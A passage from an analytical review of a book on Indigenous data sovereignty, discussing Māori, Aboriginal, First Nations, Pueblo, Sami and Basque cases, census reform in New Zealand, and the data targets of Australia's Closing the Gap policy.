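The team gets six of the ten points for people and projects. A committee could then approve the request, decline it or ask for more information. Here it might ask the team to name a local liaison, one of the requests Stats NZ said it could make of researchers.

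Adding up points lets strengths in one area make up for a serious gap in another, so a team with no relationship to the community could still score eight out of ten. The published guidelines, Stats NZ's *Ngā Tikanga Paihere* (2020), set out an expectation for each concept instead of a points scale and leave more to the reviewers' judgement. Letters from community leaders count as evidence of support, but opposition does not block a study, and researchers should keep engaging with those who object. Recommendations for approval go to the Government Statistician. The framework probably improves many proposals, but it does not give an iwi the power to refuse one.

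### Equal explanatory power in health research

Māori epidemiologists had used the phrase "equal explanatory power" in a more exact sense long before the agreement with Stats NZ. In the book's thirteenth chapter, Sarah-Jane Paine, Donna Cormack and colleagues explain it as a rule for designing surveys, under which a study should include enough Māori participants that researchers can analyse their health in as much depth as everyone else's.

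In a population that is 15 percent Māori, a representative survey of 10,000 people would include 1,500 Māori and 8,500 others. Since the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the margin for Māori would be about 2.4 times as wide as the margin for everyone else. Recruiting 5,000 from each group makes the two margins roughly equal. Statisticians often call this "over-sampling" Māori, but Paine and colleagues reply that health research has over-sampled non-Māori for years.

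They make a similar point about age. To compare death rates between populations of different ages, researchers weight each age group to match a standard population. An older standard gives more weight to deaths from heart disease and cancer, and a younger one to deaths in childhood. Māori are a young population, so the usual international standard produces rates that reflect non-Māori experience more closely. Using an Indigenous standard can change the size of the gap between Māori and non-Māori, and even the ranking of causes of death.

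Paine and colleagues also defend comparisons between Māori and non-Māori, which some critics see as measuring Māori against a settler norm. They argue that Māori have a right to monitor the Crown, and that unequal death rates are evidence of how the health system treats people. This helps with the difficulty in Walter and Carroll's argument, since the same figure can be read as a government's failure or as a defect in the population, depending on how it is explained. But agencies may not keep using better methods. The Ministry of Health appeared to have dropped equal explanatory power from the design of its national health survey, even though it acknowledged that the principle mattered to its Treaty obligations.

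### The case for one public system

Stats NZ has its own reasons for wanting to use linked records more widely. Its *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) on changes to the census says that more people resist filling in forms and that keeping response rates up costs more each time. Extra spending raised the response rate in 2023, but the rates for some groups still fell short of their targets. Records that agencies already hold could supply figures every year instead of every five, and a storm during census week would disrupt data collection less. Māori organisations would also benefit from more frequent figures, provided the records described their people accurately.

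The political case against separate Māori authority has mostly been about public services and the constitution, but it also affects data. The coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First that took office in 2023 told agencies to provide services according to need rather than ethnicity, and abolished the Māori Health Authority in 2024. ACT's Treaty Principles Bill would have defined the Treaty's principles around the government's full power to govern and the equality of all citizens before the law. Parliament voted it down in April 2025, with only ACT in favour.

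Applied to data, this argument would be that one elected parliament should make the rules for everyone, because public records belong to a system all citizens pay for. There is also a practical difficulty, since many households include both Māori and non-Māori. A Māori authority that blocked the linking of housing records would therefore also be deciding about non-Māori people's data. Some Māori may also not want an iwi to have any say over their records.

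Advocates answer the charge of racial privilege by saying that their claim comes from a treaty between political communities, and that treating individuals equally does not settle what the Crown owes to iwi. This is a good answer, but it is less helpful for settling who should decide about a mixed household, which is a problem for any system of shared authority.

### What became law and what stayed voluntary

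Kukutai and Cormack feared that the state would adopt only voluntary principles. The final Algorithm Charter is voluntary for agencies to sign, and it leaves Māori data sovereignty to be considered separately.

The Privacy Act 2020 is also close to what they predicted. It requires the Privacy Commissioner to take account of cultural perspectives on privacy, which allows Māori ideas some influence. But it still protects only information about identifiable individuals, not the collective privacy they wanted.

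They were too pessimistic about statistics. The Data and Statistics Act 2022 has a section on Te Tiriti and requires the Government Statistician to engage with Māori on what the census collects and how. Because these duties are law, a later Statistician cannot simply drop them. They are modest, however. Under the New Zealand Parliament's *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill* (2026), the Statistician would have to engage with Māori at least every three years and use the results to inform decisions, but would decide which forms of engagement were adequate.

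The Act also leaves the choice of census methods to the Statistician, to protect official figures from political influence. Sporle and colleagues credited this independence with helping Māori data sovereignty to advance, because a sympathetic Statistician could act without waiting for ministers. The same independence also allows a Statistician to hear Māori objections to a method and use it anyway.

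The most detailed plan for sharing authority came from Māori experts. In 2023 Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust set up to carry out the Data Iwi Leaders Group's work, published the *Māori Data Governance Model* for use across the public service. Kukutai was its lead author and Cormack a co-author. The model covers data from collection and classification through to storage, reuse and return to Māori. Kukutai and Cormack's chapter had allowed for this kind of limited but worthwhile governance. Publication did not oblige any agency to adopt the model. In November 2025 Kukutai told RNZ that Māori trust in Stats NZ "isn't great", after what she considered a failure to implement Māori data governance.

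The agreement with iwi leaders did produce results. Stats NZ released iwi figures from the 2023 census partly through Te Whata, a website that Te Kāhui Raraunga had developed for iwi. Stats NZ's *Census Release Of Iwi Data A Significant Resource For Te Whata* describes the release as work under the Mana Ōrite agreement, so the agreement was still operating almost a year after the change of government. Stats NZ has also continued to work with individual iwi. Waatea News' *Ngāti Apakura Partners With Stats NZ to Reconnect Whānau Through Data* (2026) reports that the two are working together to find descendants whose families had scattered or joined neighbouring tribes. This is a very direct example of data for governance, since an iwi cannot consult or serve people it does not know about.

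### A census without a census form for everyone

In May 2025 the Cabinet endorsed the Government Statistician's plan to replace the traditional census with one built mainly from administrative records. An annual survey would start in 2027 and grow to 60,000 households, with "tailored solutions" for Māori and other groups that are difficult to measure. Annual census figures would begin in 2030.

The survey matters a great deal to iwi because few agencies record iwi affiliation. At sixty thousand households, or roughly one in thirty, it would reach only about 100 members of an iwi of 3,000 in a year, too few for reliable figures on housing or language in a given district. The tailored solutions would have to fill the gap, and Te Kāhui Raraunga told the parliamentary committee considering the bill that these solutions relied on trust. Te Mana Raraunga saw possible benefits in the new method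 but did not want to give up the in-person census yet.

Trust Tairāwhiti, in Gisborne, had already found that administrative records couldn't give it a baseline measure of how happy and connected local people were. Its research lead, Malcolm Mersham, told RNZ that the IDI was good at showing things like traffic fines, because it records what government does to people. The trust set up its own regional survey instead and found high levels of happiness and connection, even where incomes were low. Mersham would like the IDI to accept this kind of community data.

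The committee received 177 submissions, many of them asking for a review before the bill went ahead. The NZ Council for Civil Liberties pointed out in its *Submission* that an independent panel had recommended running the 2028 census like the 2023 one. The government majority still recommended passing the bill. Stats NZ promised a panel of outside experts on methods, but that panel would not reconsider the decision to change the census.

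Labour and the Greens both dissented, citing Māori data sovereignty. Labour repeated submitters' warning that the new method could undercount Māori in ways that were harder to see and therefore harder to challenge. The Greens said that engagement every three years was not a true partnership. Sporle and colleagues were evidently right that the idea would last, since two parliamentary parties now use it to judge legislation. But the main decision followed the pattern Kukutai and Cormack had described in 2018. The state chose the basis of the new census, and Māori could then comment on how it would work.

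Labour's opposition stalled the bill. Interest.co.nz's *Census changes put on ice as Labour pulls support* explains that the plan also involved changes to electoral law that needed a 75 percent majority. The minister, Scott Simpson, left the bill to the parliament elected in November 2026. Unless that parliament changes the law, the next census is due in 2028, though the Statistician can decide how to take it.

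Meanwhile, the New Zealand Government's *Cross-government plan to deliver stronger data* (2026) announced a three-year programme to make agencies' records more complete and accurate, including their ethnicity data. Better records could reduce the undercount of Māori. They would also make the IDI more useful to government, but the announcement gave Māori no role in governing the IDI.

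## Case studies from other countries

New Zealand has a single national parliament and no state governments, so a change in national government policy can alter the whole data system. Walter and colleagues also include countries with different arrangements. Australia and Canada are federations, the Pueblos of the American Southwest have their own governments, and Sweden keeps no official statistics on its Indigenous people.

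### Closing the Gap and the smoking figures

Closing the Gap is the Australian policy behind the school-attendance target that Walter and Carroll criticise. It began in the late 2000s, when the federal, state and territory governments set targets for life expectancy, child mortality, early education, literacy and numeracy, school completion, and employment. The governments also wrote the 27 indicators for measuring progress. Raymond Lovett, Roxanne Jones and Bobby Maher, epidemiologists at the Australian National University, audit the policy against five principles from a 2018 summit co-hosted by the Maiam nayri Wingara collective, to which all three belong.

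| Principles | Finding |
|---|---|
| Indigenous control of data; data structures accountable to Indigenous Peoples | Indigenous people mostly sat on advisory groups, which governments could disband. One on health data ended in 2016 |
| Data broken down by community and shown in context; data relevant to self-government | Most figures covered the whole country or a state, and the targets did not include local priorities |
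| Data that protect individual and collective interests | Constant comparison with other Australians hid improvements and reinforced a story of failure |

Smoking is their example of a hidden improvement. Between 2004–05 and 2014–15, daily smoking became less common among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, with an estimated 35,000 fewer daily smokers. But smoking also fell by a similar amount among other Australians, so the gap did not close and official reports treated the result as a failure.

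The change in a gap equals the change in the Indigenous rate minus the change in the other rate, so the gap stays the same when both rates fall equally. Suppose 50 percent of Indigenous adults and 25 percent of other adults smoke, and both rates then drop by ten points. The gap is still 25 points, although Indigenous smoking has fallen by a fifth. The disparity looks worse as a ratio, because the Indigenous rate has gone from twice the other rate to nearly 2.7 times. The gap would also narrow, without benefiting anyone, if Indigenous smoking stayed the same and everyone else smoked more.

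Lovett and colleagues therefore want governments to report change within the Indigenous population, and they credit a national programme, Tackling Indigenous Smoking, with an important part in the decline in smoking. But the comparison they distrust helps to test that claim. If smoking fell about as much among people the programme did not target, causes common to both groups, such as tobacco taxes, may explain much of the decline. A government needs the comparison to judge whether its Indigenous programmes are adding anything, as well as the change within the population to know whether lives are improving. Lovett and colleagues accept that the gap is relevant, and in a postscript they say that annual reporting against the targets made the policy's failure undeniable.

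Their history of Australian policy also gives reason to doubt that better measures would be enough. In 2007 the federal government responded to a report on child sexual abuse in the Northern Territory by sending the army into Aboriginal communities, restricting how residents could spend welfare payments and suspending the Racial Discrimination Act. The government had no data on abuse in those communities, and it disregarded the report's recommendations.

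### What the 2020 agreement has delivered on data

The chapter ends as Australia's governments were entering a new arrangement. In July 2020 they signed an agreement with the Coalition of Peaks, a body that now represents more than 80 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander community-controlled organisations. Indigenous organisations had never before been formal parties to the policy. One intended outcome of the *National Agreement on Closing the Gap* (Coalition of Peaks, 2020) is that Indigenous people have access to "locally-relevant data and information" and the capability to use it in setting priorities and monitoring progress. This wording covers data for governance more clearly than governance of data, because a community can have access to a hospital's figures without any say over who else uses them.

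Progress has been slow. A 2024 review by the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended a Bureau of Indigenous Data. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Data Policy Partnership*, the Joint Council that oversees the agreement preferred to do more work first, including setting up that partnership. The partnership first met on 16 October 2025, more than five years after the agreement, according to its *Meeting One Communique* (2025). The Coalition of Peaks and the statistics bureau co-chair it. At its second meeting, members were still working out priorities for the first twelve months.

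The agreement also requires an Indigenous-led review every three years. UTS's *Review finds misalignment of visions for closing the gap* (2025) reports that the university's Jumbunna Institute carried out the first one and the Coalition of Peaks released it in June 2025. The Joint Council on Closing the Gap had six months to respond but took eleven. In its *Response to the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander-led Review* (2026), governments and the Coalition of Peaks acknowledge that both reviews found the broader intent of the data reform "not yet being met". They list the new partnership and the choice of locations for six community data projects as progress. The bureau was still under consideration, and the parties could not agree on one of the two further actions proposed for data.

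The official measures would reveal little about authority in any case. The Productivity Commission describes the target as increasing the number of regional data projects, and the supporting indicators count things like data-sharing partnerships and regional profiles. On these indicators, a ministry that signed ten partnerships but made every decision itself would score better than one that handed a single dataset to a community.

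The Productivity Commission's *Closing the Gap Annual Data Compilation Report July 2026* (2026) is the first in the series to include data that Indigenous communities govern. It also draws on a language survey designed jointly with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, which found 177 of their languages in use. The commission now rates youth detention by its change since a baseline year, which is closer to what Lovett and colleagues asked for than measuring a gap would be.

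Governments have met one of the agreement's 19 targets, on preschool enrolment, and three more are on track. Adult imprisonment and the number of children in out-of-home care, two of the problems Walter and Carroll started from, are rising. The commissioner, Selwyn Button, said that progress had followed where governments shared power with communities. But he also said that the data needed to evaluate progress fully were still missing, and governments had not finished developing measures of power-sharing, so his claim is hard to test.

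The Productivity Commission's *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander perspectives on data* is more favourable, and reports that data sovereignty has gone from an untested idea to an integrated part of the data environment. It cites a 2024 framework that has instructions for federal departments on the Indigenous data they collect and hold. This is a real change, because the policy that Lovett and colleagues audited had no such instructions. As in New Zealand, officials adopted the idea well before they gave up any control over decisions.

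### OCAP and the Ontario agreement

In the 1990s, Canada's federal government started a health survey to fill gaps in its data on people living on reserves, and First Nations used the opportunity to set terms for research. The result was OCAP, short for ownership, control, access and possession. Under OCAP, a First Nation collectively owns information about its community, much as a person owns personal information. It controls how others collect and use that information, and has a right to access it wherever it is held. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three much easier to enforce.

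Possession is also the hardest OCAP principle to put into practice, because the federal government holds a great deal of information on First Nations through its role under the Indian Act. Robyn Rowe, Julie Bull and Jennifer Walker explain that federal privacy, access-to-information and archives laws regulate these records, and that gaps in those laws limit First Nations' authority over them.

The Ontario agreement avoids part of this problem by leaving the data where they are and giving First Nations some of the decisions about their use. Lovett and colleagues recommend it as a model for Australia. They say that any use of the province's data that directly or indirectly identifies First Nations people or communities must go through First Nations' own governance processes. They describe an agreement between the provincial government and the Chiefs of Ontario, which represents 133 First Nations.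 Rowe and colleagues instead describe agreements with ICES, the research institute that houses the province's health data.

This arrangement is stronger than New Zealand's for linked data in two ways. First Nations' processes apply to the research itself, whereas a Māori objection does not block a study. ICES also joined the federal Indian Register to Ontario's health databases as part of its work with the Chiefs of Ontario and other First Nations organisations, while New Zealand officials joined the records first and consulted Māori about access later. Researchers have since used the linked Ontario data to study diabetes, cancer, opioid use, ageing and deaths.

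The Ontario case is therefore fairly good but limited evidence that a public body can share authority over data it continues to hold. Neither chapter describes a case in which First Nations refused a study that the institute or the province wanted. Such a case would show how much authority they had gained. The Indian Register also lists only people whom federal law recognises as "status Indians". First Nations can govern research on this population, but the federal government still decides who is in it. Waikato-Tainui had the same difficulty with the census.

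Other Canadian arrangements give Indigenous peoples more control of their data. Five First Nations on Cape Breton Island own a client registry, with data-sharing agreements that include the province and the federal health department. Mustimuhw, an electronic medical record that First Nations designed and own, is used in five provinces. These successes are local, and Rowe and colleagues say Canada has no single data sovereignty movement covering First Nations, Inuit and Métis.

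They also describe the National Aboriginal Health Organization, an Indigenous institution that depended on federal money. Founded in 2000 and guided by OCAP, it ran separate centres for First Nations, Inuit and Métis research. The centres closed after the federal government cut the organisation's funding in the 2012 budget, although other bodies took over many of their programmes. Kukutai and Cormack worried that state funding would bring state control, but the risk in this case was that the government could withdraw the funding.

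### How the Pueblos govern information

Michele Suina and Carnell Chosa, from Cochiti and Jemez Pueblos in New Mexico, start from the authority that the Pueblos already exercise. They borrow the term "deep sovereignty" from the Santa Clara Pueblo scholar Anya Dozier Enos, who uses it to mean the Pueblo way of life, as distinct from the political sovereignty that American law allows tribes. Deep sovereignty is close to the Māori idea of tino rangatiratanga, because neither depends on recognition by the state.

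The Pueblos had rules about information long before anyone called them data governance. Signs in many villages forbid visitors to take photographs or make sketches, and officials may confiscate film. A village sometimes closes to outsiders, and even to mail, for two or three days during a religious event. Within the community, some knowledge is restricted to people who are ready for it or for whom it is intended. Kukutai and Cormack did not explain how collective privacy would work when a group and one of its members disagree. The Pueblo rules are at least an example of a group deciding what its members may know, though Suina and Chosa do not discuss how people challenge such decisions.

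In July 2018 nearly 700 Pueblo people met to plan a better school system, after a court found that New Mexico had failed to give Native American students a sufficient education. One of the thirteen sessions was on data. It produced six recommendations, which went into a resolution for the governors of the twenty Pueblos:

- recognise data collection as an important part of governance
- develop strategies for using data to advance Pueblo initiatives
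- develop data-sharing agreements
- consider internal and external policies for controlling data about Pueblos
- redefine "evidence-based" so that Pueblos can decide what counts as evidence
- seek larger budgets for the centres and institutes that serve tribes

The fifth recommendation may have the most practical effect. Funders often support only programmes backed by evidence, and a language programme that a village knows is working may never have had a formal trial. Letting the village define what counts as evidence would help it get funding. It could also make failing programmes harder to identify, so the change would be safer if the village also decided in advance what would count as failure.

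The last recommendation would benefit organisations like the ones Suina and Chosa work for, a tribal epidemiology centre and a leadership institute. It also responds to the session's finding that funding is a significant need. Individual Pueblos have nevertheless begun to collect data for land-use planning and to track the use of their languages, and one has set up its own board to review research. They did this without any state having to share authority. But the Pueblos still depend on outside agencies for much of their health and education data, so the recommendations include data-sharing agreements.

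Jameson Lopez writes about education data as a member of another tribe, the Quechan, and specialises in the limits of applying quantitative results to Indigenous populations. Those limits are severe for a small nation because a few students moving away can change its graduation rate by several points.

### A state that does not count its Indigenous people

Sweden recognised the Sami as an Indigenous people in 1977. A few years later, it changed its data law to prohibit processing information that reveals ethnicity or race. Per Axelsson and Christina Storm Mienna have so far found no sign that anyone discussed what this would mean for the Sami, who now cannot be identified in official statistics. The Sami Parliament manages official figures on reindeer, including herd sizes and predator numbers, but has no equivalent figures on Sami people.

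The prohibition follows a history of records being used against minorities. In the early twentieth century, Swedish scientists used church and state records to classify the Sami as a primitive race, and the Nazis used population records to find Jews. As recently as 2013, Swedish police were revealed to have a secret register of Roma, and a court later found the state guilty of ethnic discrimination.

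Axelsson and Storm Mienna held eleven focus groups with 51 Sami people in 2018 and 2019 to prepare for a large health survey. They asked who should own or govern the data. Participants suggested the Sami Parliament, health authorities and universities. Most preferred the parliament, although many doubted it had the capacity. Some feared a register of Sami could be used against them. Others thought researchers should destroy the data after use, or "rebury" them, as Sami communities had recently reburied 25 skulls that a Stockholm museum had taken for research.

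People willing to join a discussion about health research probably trust researchers more than those who stay away, so the discussion groups may understate the distrust. The participants' answers still suggest that data sovereignty involves more than control. A Sami health authority with full control over Swedish government records would have very little data to work with, and creating the missing records would revive the risk that many Sami fear most.

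Sweden is also a useful comparison for Walter and Carroll's argument about deficit statistics. It publishes no tables of Sami disadvantage, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development concluded in 2019 that the lack of data severely hampered policy for the Sami. Removing deficit data evidently does not produce good policy by itself. Walter and Carroll could reply that they want different data, chosen by Indigenous people, which the Sami also lack.

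Mexico counts its Indigenous population, so the definition it uses matters. Oscar Figueroa Rodríguez sets out the criteria its census has used, alongside national indicators of deprivation. Counting people who speak an Indigenous language will give a different total from counting those who consider themselves Indigenous, so if a government allocates money by population, the wording of the census question affects the allocation.

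### Whose victims count?

Joxerramon Bengoetxea's chapter on the Basque Country is about records of political violence. Bengoetxea provisionally concludes that the Basques are not an Indigenous people, mostly because they do not identify as one, and prefers the term "data governance" to "data sovereignty". Two public institutions keep competing records of the violence. Spain's Memorial Centre for the Victims of Terrorism focuses on people harmed by ETA, the armed separatist group that dissolved in 2018. The Basque Parliament's Gogora Institute covers a century, including the Civil War, the Franco dictatorship, ETA's attacks and unlawful state violence.

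Bengoetxea cites Basque government research showing that ETA's share of killings depends heavily on the period counted. Between 1960 and 2013, ETA killed 837 people, paramilitary groups linked to the state killed 73, and state agents killed 94, so ETA was responsible for about 83 percent of these deaths. But approximately 20,000 Basques were killed between 1936 and 1945, during the Civil War and the first years of the dictatorship. If the count starts in 1936, ETA's share falls to about 4 percent.

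Categories can be just as contentious in individual cases. Melitón Manzanas, the first person ETA set out to kill, was a police chief who had collaborated with the Gestapo and was involved in torture. A database with separate columns for victims and perpetrators would need to list him in both.

The chapter stretches the concept of Indigenous data sovereignty, since by Bengoetxea's own reasoning the people concerned are not Indigenous, but it is still informative about how authority is shared within a state. The Basques have a parliament, a statistical office and a memorial institute, so they can publish their own count. But when neighbouring Navarre passed a law to recognise victims of far-right groups and public servants, Spain's Constitutional Court struck it down for intruding on powers reserved to the state. A regional government could therefore gather evidence about the victims but not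 grant them that legal status.

Gustavo Rojas-Páez and Colleen Alena O'Brien write about narratives of Indigenous victimhood in Colombia as the country emerges from armed conflict. Their case fits the concept of Indigenous data sovereignty more easily than the Basque one, because the victims are Indigenous and the book's definition of data includes information and knowledge, which would cover a survivor's testimony. It deals less with the statistics that most contributors discuss and more with who may tell a people's history.

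### Comparing accounts by insiders

Many of these contributors are assessing their own movement or their own work. Lovett, Rowe, Walker and Figueroa Rodríguez are founding members of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, and Walker co-wrote research that the Canadian chapter cites on Ontario. Axelsson and Storm Mienna were preparing a survey that needed Sami participants. This closeness gives them knowledge that outsiders would struggle to obtain, particularly about communities such as the Pueblos that deliberately restrict information. It may also make them less likely to look for arrangements that failed.

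Tennille Marley and Rebecca Tsosie, who wrote the two chapters on institutions in general, hold similar positions. Marley, a White Mountain Apache scholar, writes on the role of universities and works at one. Tsosie, who writes on law, is a Yaqui law professor and an appellate judge for two tribes. Both subjects matter to the cases above, because universities hold much of the research data on Indigenous people, and the Ontario agreement and the Navarre ruling both depended on who had legal authority.

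The cases have no common measure of success. Rowe and colleagues point to agreements and completed studies, Suina and Chosa to a large meeting and its recommendations, and Axelsson and Storm Mienna to opinions. The Ontario case shows that shared decisions about public health data are possible. To show that such arrangements improve health or schooling, researchers would need to make comparisons over time, for example between diabetes care for First Nations people in Ontario and in a province without an agreement. Even then, it would be difficult to attribute any difference to the agreement, since a province willing to share authority over data may also be more willing to pay for clinics.
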